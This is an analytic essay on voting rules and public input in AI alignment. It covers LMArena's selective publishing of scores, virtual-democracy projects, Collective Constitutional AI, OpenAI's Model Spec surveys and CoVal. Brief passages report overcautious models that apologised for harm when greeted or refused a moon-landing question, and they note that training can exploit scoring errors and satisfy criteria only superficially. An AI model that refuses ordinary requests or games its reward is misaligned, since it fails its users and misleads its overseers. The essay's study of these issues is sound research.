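LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has the most in common with RLHF. Anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by their scores. RLHF reward models score answers in the same way, but the alternatives on LMArena belong to companies that strongly want to win.

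*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10 models in private testing over roughly the same period, and the researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

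This inflates scores because every score contains some luck. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimated strength of version $k$, and the estimates vary at all, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k].$$

To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. On the site's Elo-style scale, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52 percent of votes, so a little luck can move a model several places. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that margin represents a 95 percent interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

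Different versions can bring larger gains. Two variants of a bigger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap could reflect a real difference in quality, and a company that releases the better variant has partly earned its rank. But Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use. Their simulations are less convincing than the live tests, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

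Companies can also use data on what voters ask and prefer to raise their models' rank on the leaderboard. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70 percent, their model's win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks.

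Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. In November 2024 they asked the organisers about unequal treatment, and the next month the organisers published a policy in which they promised to show models to voters at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues still found that, between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, compared with 3.3 percent for Reka, a small company. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release, but they want the site to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, for example at three at a time.

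Voting theory would have warned the organisers about one part of the problem. Bradley–Terry scores violate independence of clones, so a theorist would have worried about 27 similar models on one ballot. False-name-proofness, which rules out any gain from voting under several accounts, also has a counterpart for candidates who enter under several names. But the inflated scores come from choosing the luckiest of several samples, which would happen even under a rule that satisfied both axioms. Singh and colleagues attribute the inflation to a broken statistical assumption. The Bradley–Terry model assumes an unbiased sample of results, and publishing only the best one makes the sample biased.

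RLHF has the same weakness, which is why developers penalise drift from the starting model. Combining annotators' votes more fairly would not remove the need for that penalty, because any score based on a limited sample has errors that training can exploit.

### Fixed menus and authorised organisers

Of these systems, only Equal Shares uses axioms in the way that Conitzer and colleagues recommend, and it had favourable conditions. Officials in Wieliczka had approved 64 projects with known costs before anyone voted. No new project could appear during the count, so the theorems applied to the whole decision. The town then had the money to build the 30 winners and was obliged to do so, and residents could visit them.

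A developer who trains a chatbot usually has no fixed set of options to put to a vote, because the model keeps writing responses that nobody has voted on. The company also usually decides for itself whether to act on the result, with no outside authority to require it.

It could create the right conditions for some decisions, though. A company could publish 40 candidate principles and promise to adopt ten, then let an independent body run the vote by Equal Shares and announce the winners. The same body would also need the right to test the finished model, because users can't check whether a model follows a principle as easily as residents of Wieliczka can check whether the town has planted a meadow.

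## What happened when votes set an algorithm's decisions?

The residents of Wieliczka voted once, on a list of 64 projects. People can't vote on every decision when an algorithm makes thousands a year, but the algorithm can learn to predict their votes and count the predictions instead, a method researchers call virtual democracy. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues suggested something like it in 2017, and others soon tried it on self-driving cars and food donations. A related project set priorities among kidney patients. These are the closest precedents for the simulated votes that Conitzer and colleagues later proposed for language models.

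### An average of 1.3 million drivers

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose between two outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, such as hitting a wall and killing the passengers or swerving into pedestrians. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a program that picks an outcome. They meant it as a last resort, for when the car can't avoid the accident and the law doesn't settle what to do.

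The program describes each outcome $x$ by 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there are, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant woman, male athlete or dog. For each visitor $i$, the program finds the weights $\beta_i$ that make that person's choices as probable as possible, if the chance of preferring $x$ to $z$ is

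$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big).$$

The function $\Phi$ comes from the normal distribution and turns a gap in scores into a probability, much as $\sigma$ does in the Bradley–Terry model.

Visitors made about 14 choices each on average, too few to determine 23 weights reliably. In simulated elections with 20 features and 20 voters, models learned from 30 choices per person produced the right winner 74.6 percent of the time, rising to 88.2 percent with 100 choices per person. Many of these errors should cancel out among a million voters, but the individual models are imprecise.

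There is no time to run a million models before a crash, so the program averages everyone's weights beforehand and picks the outcome that scores highest on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues justify this with a theorem. They treat the averaged model as an electorate whose rankings come from the average scores plus random variation. Any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for moving up in someone's ranking will then choose the outcome with the highest average score, or at least include it in a tie. First-choice voting, the Borda count and the Copeland rule all qualify, so it no longer matters which one the designer picks.

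But the rules agree only because averaging has removed the disagreement between people. In the earlier colour example, red has the highest average utility, so every rule covered by the theorem picks red. If the five people cast their own votes, blue would win under first-choice voting and Copeland. The theorem covers disagreement that is random variation around one average voter, and standard RLHF treats disagreement the same way.

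Averaging the individual models seems to have changed few decisions in this case. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model's choice matched that of a Borda count over the individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1 percent with ten. The test doesn't show whether the individual models accurately represented people.

### What a minority gets from an average

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how averaging treats a minority. They imagined two groups whose members agree among themselves, with the minority making up a share $\alpha$ of the population. Each group's weights form an arrow of the same length, and the angle $\varphi$ between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. The average points somewhere between them. In their setup, the minority gets its way in this share of the disputed cases:

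$$\frac{1}{\varphi}\arctan\left(\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}\right).$$

The minority wins a smaller share of the disputes when the groups disagree about more cases. A minority of 30 percent wins 28 percent of the disputes if the groups disagree about a third of all cases, 26 percent if they disagree about half, and only 13 percent if they disagree about five sixths.

If people answer honestly, averaging still serves this minority better than a majority vote on each case, which would give it nothing. But the majority can pull the average in any direction it likes by exaggerating its weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups settle into a stable pair of reports, though for some preferences no such pair exists.

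Repeated voting is also a problem for public websites. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theorem to other definitions of a better outcome, including one based on majority preference, but leaves the problems of false reports and repeated voting unsolved.

### Should a car obey popular opinion?

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that if even ethicists can't agree on the right principles, a car can follow an approximation that society agrees on. But a popular answer can still be wrong. In some of the dilemmas, visitors chose between saving men and women, or fit people and large people. If most visitors would rather save an athlete, the car would learn to sacrifice a larger person because of their build. The visitors had nothing at stake, and they weren't a random sample of the people a car might hit. Collecting more answers would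 cancel out careless clicks, but it wouldn't correct a prejudice that most people share.

The researchers raise part of this objection themselves. They question whether gender and profession should help "determine who lives and who dies", and note that the dilemmas leave out how likely each person is to be hurt and how badly. They see some of these faults as limits of a first version. Designers could add ethical and legal principles over time and use the vote only for cases that those principles leave open.

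This is a sensible way to use a vote, but it means accepting the critics' main point. A designer who sets the weight on gender to zero overrules everyone who gave it weight, and has to justify that decision on grounds other than popularity.

### Dividing up donated food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. On a busy day, a staff member might have to place more than 100 donations. Staff often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 percent of the recipients received 70 percent of the donations. Sharing the food more fairly could mean longer drives for the volunteers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had the people involved settle this trade-off by designing an algorithm together.

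There were 23 participants, counting a couple who volunteered together as one. Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food did not take part because they knew little about how deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the time since their last delivery. A program learned how much weight each person gave each factor, in the same way as for the Moral Machine. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, then chose which of the two models should vote for them. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

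What people said they wanted depended partly on how the researchers asked. One staff member focused on travel time when she compared organisations, because the questions reminded her of her daily work, but she favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule. A man from a recipient organisation rejected a learned model that predicted 90 percent of his answers and chose his own rule, which predicted 76 percent, because he thought policy should follow principles. So a model can predict someone's choices well and still not be the one they want to represent them.

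For each donation, every model ranks the eligible organisations and a Borda count combines the rankings. The program then shows a member of staff the top twelve, with reasons, and the staff member makes the final choice. Almost all the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others, and the researchers averaged their suggestions:

| Group | Participants | Share of the votes | Votes per person, out of 100 |
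|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One member of staff therefore counts for as much as eight donors. The participants reasoned that staff understand the whole operation, while donors have no part in it after they hand over the food. The unequal weights violate anonymity, but the donors agreed that they should have the least say, which is a better justification than a developer could give for weights it had chosen alone.

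### Why they used the Borda count

Virtual democracy gives designers a reason to prefer the Borda count that doesn't apply to ordinary elections. The votes are predictions, so some will be wrong. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues) proves that Borda tends to give the same result despite such errors, while rules that always follow pairwise majorities do not.

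Suppose 51 of 100 people rank A just above B, and the other 49 rank B first and A last out of ten options. A rule that follows majorities must put A above B. But a model predicting these rankings is more likely to confuse two options that a person ranks side by side than two at opposite ends of the list. If it swaps A and B for one in ten of the 51, A's support falls to about 46, and B wins the majority. Under the Borda count, which scores options by their position in each ranking, B is far ahead with or without the errors.

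The proof requires the true Borda scores to be far enough apart, and it doesn't show that Borda's winner is the one people should want. In this example, a majority prefers A. Still, the theory helped the designers choose a rule for a practical reason, as Conitzer and colleagues hoped it would.

### Fairer deliveries, at least on paper

The researchers replayed 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared the algorithm's choices with those the staff had made:

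| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = all organisations get the same number) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the least-served half | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food would have gone to more organisations and to poorer areas, with slightly shorter drives. The voting's contribution is less clear. Picking organisations at random produced an even lower Gini index, 32, although it did not favour poorer areas. Staff tended to pick organisations they had recently used, and any program that kept track of past deliveries could have corrected that. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) designed another matching algorithm using the same charity's data and report that it also made the allocation much fairer. Every group of participants ranked distance among its top three factors and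 favoured organisations in greater need, so other voting rules might have led to similar choices.

In interviews, all the participants said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of different groups made the algorithm seem fairer. One called it "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Another thought the algorithm was fair but trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most. The participants had volunteered and spent hours with the researchers, and one thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust them. Three found it hard to think of an alternative to the Borda voting rule. There was no comparison group, so the interviews can't separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of being consulted.

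*WeBuildAI* describes use in the field as the next step. Seven years later, co-author Ariel Procaccia still used the historical data to illustrate the system's performance when he taught it (Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*). There seems to be no published report that the charity adopted the algorithm long term.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm searches for the combination of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. When several combinations would help the same number of people, the choice between them can depend on details of the software. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's judgments to break these ties.

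The researchers first asked 100 online workers which facts about a patient should and shouldn't count. They chose age, drinking habits and other health problems from the most popular answers. They gave each two possible values (30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission), which made eight patient profiles. Another 289 workers then compared all 28 pairs of profiles, and the researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers.

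The method in effect holds a vote, although Noothigattu and colleagues say that "voting does not take place" in it. Each worker compared every pair of profiles and each profile had its own score, so the fitted scores rank the profiles by how often workers chose them, which is a Borda count. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks came first, chosen in 94 percent of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer came last with 6 percent.

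The adapted algorithm finds the largest number of patients it can match, then picks the combination of that size with the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of matching. Both versions matched about 62 percent of patients overall. The original treated all profiles alike, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of this change affected pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Other pairs did about equally well under both versions, so the public's views about drinking and age mattered mainly for patients in the hard-to-match pairs.

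Noothigattu and colleagues object that if people prefer a young patient nine times out of ten, that doesn't mean saving that patient is worth nine times as much. But the matches hardly changed when Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, so the problem made little difference here.

The top patient profile scores 1, and the next two score 0.24 and 0.10. An algorithm that maximised the total score could therefore save one patient with the top profile instead of two with the others. Freedman and colleagues ruled this out because nobody in the survey had compared one life with two. They also advise against using their weights in a real exchange without involving doctors, patients and other stakeholders.

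### How much did the voting rule matter?

| | Self-driving cars | Food donations | Kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgments | 1.3 million website visitors | 23 people involved with the charity | 289 online workers |
| What the program learns | Weights for each person, then one average | Weights for each person | One score per profile for everyone |
| How it combines them | Averages the weights | Borda count, weighted by group | Bradley–Terry, in effect a Borda count |
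| What it decides | Who dies in an unavoidable crash | Which organisations to recommend | Which of several equally large matches to use |
| Tested on | Generated dilemmas | Past donations | Simulated patients |

None of these studies reports how many decisions would have changed under a different voting rule. The explicit vote was most useful at the food charity because it kept people's models separate until each decision. Participants could argue about how much each group should count, and staff could see how each group ranked an organisation. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives and found that many didn't, which an average computed in advance would have hidden.

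The choice of features probably mattered more than the choice of rule. In the kidney study, few people thought race was an acceptable reason to prefer one patient to another, so profiles left it out and no voter could use it. Lee and colleagues left out the organisations' addresses and types because these might prompt assumptions about clients' race, gender or age. The Moral Machine included gender, so gender could affect its averaged voter's choices. Wording could also matter. The first kidney survey gave age as an example of a relevant fact, and age became the most common answer, as the researchers acknowledge.

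Voters also can't choose an option that nobody offers them. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. At the food charity, participants could say which pantry should get a load of bread, but their models couldn't vote to look for more donors in poor neighbourhoods.

### From a few features to open text

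A chatbot developer could copy the food charity's procedure quite closely by learning a model of each person, letting people choose the model that represents them, publishing each group's weight, and keeping the votes separate until the end. The charity's program took about five seconds to produce recommendations for each donation, which would be slow for a chat but acceptable for choosing training examples.

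The accuracy of the individual models may not carry over to chatbots. The food charity's learned models predicted participants' answers to new questions 83 percent of the time on average, but they needed only about eight factors, and people could read and correct the weights. Nobody can list the factors that make an essay good in the same way. A developer also can't reliably hide features such as gender or class from a language model, because it may infer them from how someone writes. Chatbots also routinely produce near-identical responses, which can change the winner of a Borda count, whereas the charity's options were separate food pantries.

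Procaccia describes generative social choice, an approach meant for cases where people's preferences are unknown and nobody has listed the options. It uses a language model to predict how satisfied a person would be with a given statement, based on their answers to a survey. The model also writes a statement for a group, aiming to make the $r$-th highest satisfaction in the group as high as possible. If $r$ is 3 and five people rate a statement 9, 8, 6, 2 and 1, its score is 6, the third-highest rating, which means at least three people are that satisfied or more.

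The mathematical guarantees assume that the language model does both tasks perfectly, so they need experimental support. A developer could check the predictions by asking people to rate the finished statements themselves. The writing is harder to check, because nobody can list every statement the model might have written and confirm that none would have satisfied the group more.

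## Has a language model been trained on a collective decision?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that experiments with public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They then trained a language model on the rules that won. The researchers believe this was one of the first times members of the public had directed a language model's behaviour as a group. The winners were chosen by an explicit voting rule, but staff picked that voting rule and made many other decisions themselves.

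### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to represent the US population by age, gender, income and region. Its tools did not allow matching by race. Participants also needed to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because people in unscreened pilots often submitted nonsense. The researchers assumed this filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product haven't discussed it recently, so the filter probably excluded far more than the other 42 percent.

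Participants used Polis, consultation software that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Only 275 statements passed moderation. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a post about the same experiment, explains that CIP alone applied the agreed criteria. Its moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, as well as statements they considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. One of these would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. Removing it made sense, because training can change how a model answers but not who may use it. Anthropic acknowledges that other cases were judgment calls.

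Polis found two opinion groups and, as usual, scored each remaining statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. If the groups contained 65 and 35 percent of the participants, roughly as they did here, the rule would treat these three statements as follows:

| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Product | Kept? |
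|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | No |
| 100% | 72% | 90% | 0.72 | No |

The third statement has the most support, but the smaller group can block it because 28 percent of its members don't agree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is accurate for minorities the software doesn't identify as a group. If 10 percent of each group belonged to a small religion and objected to a statement that everyone else supported, the product would be 0.81, and the statement would pass easily.

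The researchers chose the cut-off because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted the public version to resemble a document they knew worked in training. This is a sensible engineering reason, but it has nothing to do with how much support a rule needs before a developer may impose it on everyone.

The rule also left some difficult questions unanswered. The opinion groups disagreed about whether the AI should put the common good above individual rights or individual liberty above collective welfare, so the statements proposing each both failed. A chatbot still has to answer users who ask about such conflicts, and its answers then depend by default on the training data and the other principles.

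### From votes to training instructions

Two staff members then separately divided the winning statements into distinct ideas, three merged similar ones, and they settled their differences by consensus. Staff also reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic seeks public help to govern AI models* (2023), the final list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution.

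Merging similar principles affects how often the training uses an idea. If the training picks principles at random, three separate rules against racism will come up about three times as often as one combined rule. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinions. But some participants may have repeated an idea only because the software hadn't shown them an earlier version. Anthropic says it is not sure that merging was the right choice.

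Every surviving principle counted equally, whether its score was 0.73 or 0.96. Huang and colleagues considered using stronger principles more often but didn't try it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. If one response is friendlier and another more objective, the public's votes don't show which the model should prefer. Halpern and colleagues likewise say that Constitutional AI in general requires preference aggregation to write the constitution and further discretion to resolve its conflicts. This experiment used an explicit voting rule to choose the principles and ordinary reward learning after that.

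### Did the public's rules change the model?

To find out, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They used the same starting data, prompts, human labels for helpfulness, and random seeds for both, and got these results:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
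| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | Lower bias on all nine dimensions | Higher bias |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher |

Training on the public constitution did not measurably reduce the model's ability. The difference in harmlessness is barely significant, and a lead of 22 points means winning only about 53 percent of comparisons. It is unclear which model was less harmful, because the paper's text calls the score "harmlessness" and its table calls it "harmfulness".

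BBQ uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer, to test whether a model falls back on a stereotype. The public model did so less often, and Anthropic calls the overall difference in bias "clear but small". The improvement was especially large for disability. This is consistent with the public constitution, which includes a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, while Anthropic's had no specific principle about accessibility.

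On political questions, both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than conservatives. The public constitution did not measurably change that balance, but it made the model's answers less like those of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. This distance from the public's views need not be a failure, since participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which shouldn't simply repeat their opinions.

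The models also differed in conversation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model's answer fits a constitution that emphasises facts and objectivity, but the researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences.

These results show that changing the constitution can change the model, but not that voting produced a better constitution. The two documents also differed in subject matter and tone, and Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about accessibility without a vote. A fairer test of the voting rule would be to make two lists from the same 275 statements, one by simple majority and one by the group product, and train a model on each. The lists might be very similar, because the median statement had a polarisation score of 0.25, which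 is what 87.5 percent agreement and 12.5 percent disagreement would produce. The data are public, so a researcher could measure the overlap before paying for training.

Decisions that nobody voted on also had large effects. The first versions of both models were so cautious that they could respond to "hey" by apologising for previous harmful answers. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. They also trained both models on the same prompts. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts. For example, a model can't learn much from a principle about disabled users if few of its training conversations involve accessibility.

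The researchers also didn't directly test whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Participants can't tell from a bias benchmark whether the model adopted the rule they voted for.

Participants read in their instructions that researchers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". But the trained model was a research model, and when Anthropic announced the results, Claude still relied on a constitution that employees had put together. Anthropic later added one principle based on the public process, about accessibility for people with disabilities, according to its model card for Claude 3 (2024). The public constitution therefore influenced a commercial model, but Anthropic decided which part of it to use.

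### Public comments on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input and described pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Its larger project in 2025 produced the dataset of rankings from 19 countries that could help show how often voting rules disagree. OpenAI used those rankings to find places where the public and the Spec might disagree.

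Participants ranked responses without reading the Spec, and OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to it. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

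The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model's rankings, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the model might have agreed with people whatever was in the Spec. OpenAI could check by having the model rank the responses again, first without the Spec and then with some of its rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80 percent, the figure would be little evidence that people support the Spec.

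Two methods turned the disagreements into amendments, and neither used a voting rule. In the first, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But one researcher can't read the comments of a million people, and another researcher might draw different conclusions from the same comments.

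OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others, and set others aside because of principle or feasibility. OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended but had worded ambiguously. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants* observes that organisations can more readily adopt public input that fits their existing values. The proposals that are easiest to adopt may therefore change the Spec least.

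The survey led OpenAI to change the Spec, but OpenAI didn't report testing whether a model trained on the amended version behaved differently. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

The follow-up project, CoVal, did use an explicit formula. Participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, where a negative score meant the chatbot should avoid something. They could also write criteria of their own, which nobody else rated. Hitzig and colleagues gave each criterion the weight

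$$\bar r\,n^{1/4},$$

where $\bar r$ is its average rating and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

The small exponent gives individuals a lot of influence. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has a weight of $5 \times 2 = 10$. One person who writes a criterion and rates it 10 gives it the same weight. If the exponent were 1, the formula would add up everyone's ratings, and the first criterion would outweigh the second by 80 to 10. If it were 0, the number of people wouldn't matter, and the second criterion would count twice as much as the first. The researchers chose the exponent, which determines how much a widely shared view counts relative to one person's strong opinion.

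In a validation study, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare existing GPT-5 models and presented CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. They warned that a model trained to maximise the scores might learn to satisfy the criteria only superficially.

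### Formal rules for statements written by AI

Other researchers have built systems that combine formal rules with a language model that writes the options. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed generative social choice, the approach Procaccia describes, to produce a short list of statements that represents a group. Its main guarantee, balanced justified representation, protects people who agree with one another and are numerous enough to deserve a statement.

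With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people are numerous enough. If all 20 would rate some possible statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them must receive a statement that they rate 8 or higher. The method works as follows:

1. Find the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating.
2. Assign it to the 20 people who like it most, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

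This works because all 20 members of the group were still waiting when the first of them was assigned a statement, so a statement that 20 people rated at least 8 was available. The method chose the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, so all 20 people who received it, including that first member, must also have rated it at least 8. The guarantee does not cover the other 19 members of the group, who may get statements they like less.

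According to Lazar and Manuali, the researchers applied the method to rules for personalising chatbots. By the researchers' measures, GPT-4's statements represented the group better than those the participants had written. The survey on abortion policy mentioned earlier came from the same project. A representative list deliberately includes conflicting views, so a developer could use it to design several versions of a chatbot but would need another rule to choose a single default.

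Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to find one statement that a whole group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. People write their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The group then criticises the winning statement, and the system uses the criticisms to write new drafts.

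The Schulze method compares two options by looking for chains of majority wins between them. A chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest win. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beat B with 12 votes, B beat C with 13, and C beat A with 15. The chain from B through C to A has strength 13, while A's direct win over B has strength 12, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, by 13 to 12, and wins.

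The Schulze method suits this job because it chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, and because adding exact copies of a draft doesn't change which other draft wins. The second property is useful when a language model writes all the options. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, but that comparison tested the whole system, so we can't tell whether the Schulze method did better than a Borda count would have. The vote chose a statement for people to read, and nobody trained a chatbot to follow it.

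Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions altogether and use them to improve public debate instead. A compromise is to let a model draft the options and have people vote on them. Lazar and Manuali describe another project that did this, in which a language model looked for policies that participants could agree on, experts refined them, and the public then voted on each policy and on the whole set.

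### Who decides in 2026?

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, written with comments from outside experts. It is a long document that explains the company's reasoning rather than a list of short principles. If the parties whose instructions Claude follows disagree about safety, the constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say. It contains no rule for combining the public's preferences and gives the public no binding vote.

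OpenAI is more explicit about wanting public input, but it doesn't promise to follow it. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec "an evolving document" and says the company is investing in feedback methods such as collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control". The Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers', and developers' above users'. This ranking determines whose instructions the model follows when they conflict, but not how to combine the views of people who disagree about what the instructions should be. In its 2025 report, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt public proposals about rules higher in the ranking.

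Both companies give reasons for caution. OpenAI notes that participants judged one prompt at a time and may not have considered the wider effects. For example, many people might want help tailoring a political message to one reader, but few would want a campaign to send millions of such messages. OpenAI's reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably infer what a user intended. Huang and colleagues say they take seriously the responsibility of invoking "democratic legitimacy or public will" to justify a model's principles. They warn against treating about 1,000 people as speaking for the American public, let alone for everyone who uses a chatbot.

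These are good reasons to ask better questions and recruit more people, but weaker reasons to leave every final decision to the company, whose employees are an even smaller and less representative group. Participants could also consider the risk of mass manipulation if the organisers explained it before the vote.

In *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), Aviv Ovadya and colleagues propose a way to hand over authority gradually. Their framework ranks organisations by how much power they give to democratic processes. At the lower levels, a public process only informs the organisation's decisions. At higher levels its results are binding, and eventually the public also has a say in which questions the process decides. Ovadya and colleagues treat Collective Constitutional AI as a promising early step, but a company that can choose which results to use is still near the bottom of this scale.

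A company could give the public more power without giving it control of everything. Before its survey, OpenAI could have published a list of excluded subjects, such as targeted political persuasion, and promised to adopt any amendment on other subjects that won at least 70 percent support in every participating region. It would have kept its safety limits, but it could not have rejected a qualifying amendment after seeing the votes. Such a promise would also answer critics who, as Lazar and Manuali report, dismiss consultations funded by technology companies as "democracy-washing".
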